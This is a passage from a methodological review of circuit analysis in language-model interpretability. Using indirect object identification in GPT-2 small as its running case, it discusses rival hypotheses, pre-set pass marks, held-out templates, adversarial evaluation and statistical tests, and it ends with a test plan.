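The transfer tests also depend on which connections the circuit keeps. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the universal core by 22 to 85 percentage points. Such tests could make two circuits look interchangeable when they work on both groups only because of the extra connections.

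Comparing connections cannot show whether the same connection carries different information in each group. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or within components, where Franco and colleagues found the differences in IOI. Patching an intermediate result tests for such differences more directly, if researchers can predict the effect of the patch.

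The name and letter versions of IOI would be a good test case. Their circuits do not transfer in either direction in any of the three models, and they share only 30% to 39% of their connections. But Rai and colleagues measured what each circuit does on its own, so it is unclear whether ablating the connections specific to the letter circuit would affect the full model's performance on names.

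## Practices that let a dataset count against its hypothesis

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing whether the descriptions are correct. It defines understanding a network as being able to use the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. A dataset built from a few templates cannot test a claim that broad, but researchers can still make choices before, during and after the search for a circuit that give the data a chance to contradict their hypothesis.

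### Before the search: rivals, pass marks and a log

The easiest precaution is a written list of rival algorithms that includes, for each pair, at least one kind of prompt on which the two give different answers. This corrects a dataset whose design makes the rivals give the same answers. The paired prompts for entity binding worked this way, because each mechanism predicted a different answer. The precaution requires some extra prompts, a few of them awkward to read. The list should also state what each rule predicts in unclear cases, such as a sentence that repeats both names.

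Researchers can also set pass marks in advance, so that they cannot quietly narrow a claim after it misses one. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) did this for a transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks whether brackets match. One mark required the average divergence between the model's predictions and those of an exact algorithm for the task to stay below 0.0001. The divergence was 1.74 times that limit, and McCann reported it as a miss.

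The same study shows how a pass mark can become impossible to miss. McCann had planned to predict the effect of patching each component from gradients and required a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects. In three of five trained models the correlation was negative. McCann then switched to calculating the prediction with integrated gradients, and the correlation rose above 0.9995. But integrated gradients must equal the measured effect apart from rounding, so the test could no longer fail. McCann acknowledges the problem and treats the comparison between separately trained models as the real test. The correlations there were between 0.52 and 0.69, a clear failure. A pass mark therefore needs to come with a description of a result that would miss it.

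Before running the main analysis of the IOI circuit, Mahale published his plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible result, so that he could not present either result as a surprise.

Logging what each filter removes takes little effort and exposes selection on the outcome. Mahale's study shows why this matters, although he filtered analyses instead of prompts. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings, split equally among four measures of a circuit's success. His rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit in 8,279 of them. One measure lost only 13 of its 3,960 combinations while another lost 3,083, and the first ended up supplying 52% of the results he analysed instead of the planned 25%. Readers can allow for this imbalance because he published the counts. To judge a correctness filter on prompts, they need similar counts for each kind of prompt.

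### During the search: errors, templates and names

Prompts that the model gets wrong belong in a separate group, so that researchers can measure error agreement as well as faithfulness. At the error rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small on IOI, collecting 500 errors takes about 57,000 prompts, compared with little more than 500 for the same number of correct answers.

Held-out prompts usually share their templates with the search set. Splitting by template and by name instead makes the test harder. Suppose researchers search for a circuit using 10 of the 15 IOI templates and 60 of the 100 names. They can then score it on four groups:

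| | Names used in the search | New names |
|---|---|---|
| **Templates used in the search** | new combinations of familiar parts | dependence on particular names |
| **New templates** | dependence on particular wording | both at once |

If a circuit does well on prompts from the templates used to find it and badly on prompts from new templates, it probably reflects something about the wording of the original templates. Holding out templates leaves a smaller search set and gives only a rough estimate of how well the circuit generalizes, because five held-out templates are only five independent cases, however many prompts researchers generate from them.

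A held-out split makes up for a dataset's restricted range only if the held-out items differ from the rest in the relevant way. Holding out five of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates would not have revealed that the algorithm fails when the recipient's name recurs. Researchers should therefore hold out whole kinds of sentence as well as individual templates.

Researchers can also delay naming an algorithm until they have extracted the computation. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searches for the few directions in a model's activations that both vary across prompts and affect the output. He checks by ablation that these directions are necessary and sufficient for the task, then fits an equation to how they change.

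Schiffman tested an equation-fitting method on three small transformers trained to predict a random process with four states, whose rules he knew. The models had very different weights, but the fitted equations recovered the process's characteristic values in all three. On modular addition, the method found the rotations that earlier researchers had identified only after guessing the algorithm. This removes one source of circularity, because the method does not need a hypothesis about the algorithm's steps. Researchers still choose the output to explain, which for subject-verb agreement was the scores of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was". They also choose the prompts, and the method cannot recover a computation that those prompts do not trigger.

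### After the search: the worst inputs

A circuit can have a high average score and still fail completely on some prompts. To find such prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits: IOI, greater-than, and docstring, a Python documentation task. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. The corrupted prompt in each pair supplied the activations outside the circuit. They measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two match and has no upper limit.

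| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The pairing was harsher than in the original studies. For IOI, the corrupted sentence could mention a different place and object, whereas the earlier experiments had kept them the same. The researchers defend the change by pointing out that no step of the proposed algorithm depends on the place or the object. When they also ran the test with the original pairing, the circuits did better on average, but the worst IOI pair was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

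The worst cases have different explanations in different tasks. For greater-than, the ten worst pairs combine a late year such as 1694, which allows few endings, with a corrupted year such as 1601, which allows almost any. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten. For docstring, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", which did not appear in the original function. This failure depends on both the circuit and the corrupted prompt, so researchers would need to test other corrupted prompts to tell how much of it comes from the circuit.

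The IOI failures look more like a gap in the explanation. On the worst prompt, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". The researchers note that many of the worst prompts involve romantic objects and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs mention a kiss or a necklace, but the other four mention a basketball.

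In all ten pairs, the recipient also has a typically female name, the giver has a typically male one, and every name in the corrupted sentence is typically male. The missing components might therefore carry information about gender instead of romance. The search found a weakness, but its ten worst cases cannot show which explanation is right, because romance and this gender pattern occur together in all of them. Researchers could separate the two by combining the same objects with every pairing of male and female names.

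The size of the divergences is also uncertain. In two of the ten pairs, the circuit's most likely word is the correct name, which should keep the divergence well below the 13 or more reported for those pairs. The researchers obtained the predicted words in a separate run, and those predictions are inconsistent with the reported divergences.

The search for bad cases needs fairly few independent pairs. The researchers calculated that about 1,282 are enough to set an upper limit on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, if the limit is the sample's 96th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts of each kind, so the researchers suggest counting them as only 1,000 independent cases.

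Random sampling also misses any failures on prompts that the templates can't produce. The IOI dataset had eight objects, and the researchers expect that the circuit could do very badly on others.

### Formal tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

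- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that researchers added at random.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two were in transformers built to follow a known algorithm using Tracr, a tool that turns written programs into transformers. Researchers had found the other four by hand, including the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence.

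| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The Tracr results suggest that the tests can identify a correct circuit. Among the circuits that failed, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

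Two easier tests compared circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. Removing any of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

The removal test also gave an odd result for IOI and greater-than, where replacing the whole model's activations with ones from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead. They conclude that the removal test is not enough to judge a circuit, partly because its results depend on the prompts that supply the replacements.

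In Shi and colleagues' equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes when the test detects no difference, and tests on small datasets often miss real differences. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often theirs would do so. They also used the prompts from the original studies, so their tests can show that a circuit is wrong for those prompts, but a circuit that passes may still be consistent with several algorithms that agree on them.

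### Other defensible choices and new samples

Two researchers who study the same model with the same tool may choose different settings, each with a published precedent. Mahale tested how much the conclusion depends on these choices by varying seven of them for the IOI task in GPT-2 small: the search method, the type of ablation, the source of replacement activations, the measure of success, the size threshold, the prompt templates, and the random sample of prompts. He planned 18,480 combinations. One search method crashed in every run, which left 15,840, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit.

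A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components take part. Mahale chose this form because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe their systems' logic, and companies might offer circuits as evidence. He had decided in advance that a statement would be reliable enough to submit to a regulator only if at least 80% of analyses agreed on it. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of analyses, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next, produced by 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

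Standardising one choice at a time did not solve the problem:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs of analyses that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Prompt templates | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The last two rows show that swapping one set of standard IOI prompts for another changes little. Mahale compared only two versions of these prompts and included no sentences designed to separate rival algorithms, so the dataset may still matter more than these rows suggest. Much of the disagreement also came from differences in circuit size, and it was far smaller among circuits of equal size.

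He had predicted that the statements would disagree more than the circuits' answers did, by at least 10 percentage points. The overall gap was 33 points, but this average was misleading, because the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten circuit sizes and negative at five of those six. He published both the overall result and the results by size. The study covers one model and one task, and a planned repeat on Pythia 160M had not yet run. The full grid took 1,320 searches, which is feasible for GPT-2 small but would take a lot of compute for a large model. A researcher could vary only two or three choices with much less compute.

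Resampling addresses the narrower question of whether a different sample of prompts would lead to the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. They drew prompts at random from the existing dataset with repeats allowed (a bootstrap), generated new datasets from the same source, and reworded the prompts.

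| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 56.1% | 44.0% |
| New prompts from the same source | 79.0% | 30.0% |
| Reworded prompts | 79.9% | 15.0% |

A bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, which may explain why it changes the circuits more than a fresh dataset does. The rewording figures are not directly comparable with the others because the researchers did not reword the subject-verb prompts.

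Some of these circuits were also poor explanations. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, different settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections that disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Circuits this small change a lot when one connection changes. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers always report how much a circuit varies under bootstrap resampling, justify their settings and test how the circuit responds to noise.

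Reruns and resampling can show that a result is fragile, but they do not detect agreement with the hypothesis that was built into the prompts, because every bootstrap sample is drawn from those same prompts.

### Models whose algorithm is known

When a model's algorithm is known, researchers can judge an automated search without relying on a circuit that people found by hand. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers for this purpose in *INTERPBENCH*. Models that Tracr builds directly are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so they trained ordinary transformers to match a chosen algorithm step by step. During training, they swapped activations between prompts and penalised the model if its output did not change as it should under the algorithm, or if components outside the intended circuit affected the answer.

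Without the second penalty, a model could give correct answers and respond correctly to swaps inside the circuit while components outside it did part of the computation.

On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that selects whole components. This difference had been unclear when researchers compared the methods on circuits found by hand. EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC, while the simpler EAP did poorly. Most models took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor.

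One of the 86 transformers in InterpBench follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' algorithm, with steps for finding the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other. Researchers could also train one model to drop duplicated names and another to follow a rival rule, then run their prompts and search method on both. If the results look the same, the dataset cannot distinguish the rules, whatever the method reports about GPT-2 small. Makou and colleagues used small transformers with two rules for a similar purpose when comparing circuits.

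Even here, the known algorithm depends on the data, because the training holds components outside the circuit constant only for prompts like those in the training set. On other prompts, those components may affect the answer.

### Disclosing assumptions and auditing studies

Two papers from 2026 recommend making such checks part of normal reporting. Lin and Liu propose that a study making a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. The assumptions they list for activation patching include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant one, and that the measure captures the property of interest.

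A circuit study would need to add an assumption about its prompts. For IOI, the assumption might be that no other plausible rule gives the same answers as "drop duplicated names" on these sentences. Anyone who wrote this down would soon notice that it is false for the original templates.

Lin and Liu model their proposal on econometrics, but they say they want to borrow only its habit of stating assumptions, not its other machinery, and that researchers may use any causal framework or none. They concede that the habit did not end disputes in economics, but it does let critics know which assumption to attack.

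They are open about the size of their audits and sensibly rest their case on logic instead of frequency, because the larger audit is weak evidence. Two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show what the main text contains. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions.

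In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared guidelines and a public platform where researchers can post replications, failures and criticism at any time. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Their suggested guidelines include testing on held-out kinds of data, reporting negative cases, using several sets of prompts for activation patching, and checking that a method fails on random baselines.

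Lan and colleagues anticipate several objections:

- Passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigour, so they describe the guidelines as guides and want them to be one part of a wider judgement.
- Strict rules could stifle a young field, so they ask for minimal requirements.
- Early standards could fix today's mistakes in place, so they want anyone to be able to propose revisions and warn against relying on the system before people have tested it.

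The proposal cites reporting standards in biology and medicine as precedents. These make it plausible, but there is no evidence yet that such a system improves interpretability research. A checklist could also miss the problem in the IOI dataset, because a study that uses several sets of prompts meets the guideline even if every set repeats the giver's name.

### A plan for indirect object identification

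These practices produce a plan for IOI that could refute the "drop duplicated names" hypothesis. The plan uses the rules from the earlier examples and five families of prompts, each with 15 templates. Names and objects vary within every template.

| Family | Example | Drop duplicated names | Differ from the last name | Least frequent name | Not the subject of the last clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
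| A | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| B | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary smiled. John gave a drink to | no name left | Mary | tie | Mary |
| C | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary smiled. Mary waved. John gave a drink to | no name left | Mary | John | Mary |
| D | When John and Mary went to the store, John thanked Mary and gave a drink to | no name left | John | tie | Mary |
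| E | After Mary came home, Mary was thirsty. John gave a drink to | John | Mary | John | Mary |

Every pair of rules disagrees somewhere in the table. Family E matters most for testing the hypothesized algorithm because the algorithm predicts a definite answer there, and that answer is wrong. "Mary" occurs twice and "John" once, so dropping the duplicated name leaves "John". In families B, C and D, the algorithm leaves no name, so its defenders could explain almost any result.

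Researchers hold out five templates in each family, 40 of the 100 names and five of the 20 objects. They develop the analysis on the rest and use the held-out set only once. They search for a circuit separately in families A and B, because searching both together could merge two mechanisms. They exclude families C, D and E from the search to keep them as unseen kinds of sentence.

**Pass marks.** The plan fixes three in advance:

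- On family E, the algorithm fails if the model prefers "Mary" on most prompts in all five held-out templates. If each template were equally likely to favour either name, this would happen by chance one time in 32.
- On families B, C and D, the algorithm predicts a guess, so the model should choose the recipient on 40% to 60% of prompts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with an extra mention of the recipient, the figure was 76.6%, so the algorithm would already have missed this mark.
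- In every family, the circuit's logit difference should be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the full model's. The upper limit is essential, because S2 Hacking pushed the original circuit's score well above 1 on the longer prompts.

Researchers keep a log of what happens to every prompt, family by family. For example, suppose the tokenizer splits one name in ten, and the model's error rates with and without an extra mention of the recipient match those Wang and colleagues found.

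| Stage | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts generated | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Set aside because a name has several tokens | 380 | 380 |
| Remaining | 1,620 | 1,620 |
| Model prefers the recipient | 1,609 | 1,241 |
| Model prefers the giver, kept as a separate group | 11 | 379 |

A correctness filter would remove 11 prompts from family A and 379 from family B. The log shows this difference. Family B has enough errors to study, but family A would need many more prompts before researchers could say anything about its errors. Researchers can later use the 380 prompts set aside in each family to test whether the model drops names or tokens, with a measure that scores whole names.

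**Reading the result.** Family E needs a control, "After Mary came home, she was thirsty. John gave a drink to", which mentions each name once. Researchers then compare the model's preference for "Mary" in the two versions:

| Preference in family E | Compared with the control | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| John | reversed | the model drops or strongly suppresses repeated names |
| Mary, but weaker | lower | repetition pushes against a name without removing it |
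| Mary, equally strong | unchanged | repetition does not decide the answer in these sentences |

Either of the last two outcomes would refute "drop duplicated names" as a general rule. Its defenders could narrow the claim to sentences in which the giver's name occurs twice and the recipient's once. That would be legitimate if they stated the restriction, but all four rules agree on those sentences, so the narrower claim would not distinguish this rule from the other three.

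If the algorithm passed the earlier checks, researchers would run the more demanding ones. They would search all combinations of names and objects for the worst cases, repeat the circuit search on bootstrap samples, and try at least one other type of ablation and one other measure of success.

### Rivals that nobody listed

The plan tests four rules, so it would miss a fifth that agrees with the surviving rule in every family. Experience suggests that this risk is real. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo another number by using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards. People might have expected the model to carry digits, and a list of rival rules based on how people add would not have included the Fourier transform.

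Researchers can reduce the risk of overlooking a rival rule by recording answers that match none of the listed rules, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did with binding. A pattern in those answers may point to the missing rule. Searching for the inputs on which the explanation does worst also helps, because researchers don't have to guess where it will fail. Neither method helps when the unlisted rule gives the same answers as a listed one on every input the templates can produce.

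Broader data also make results harder to interpret. Patching works best when two prompts differ in one respect, and a circuit search may merge several mechanisms unless researchers group the prompts first. With a fixed budget, adding families also leaves fewer prompts in each, and so fewer errors to study. The plan for IOI keeps each family narrow enough for clean patching and varies the prompts between families instead, so a surprising result in one family still has few possible causes.
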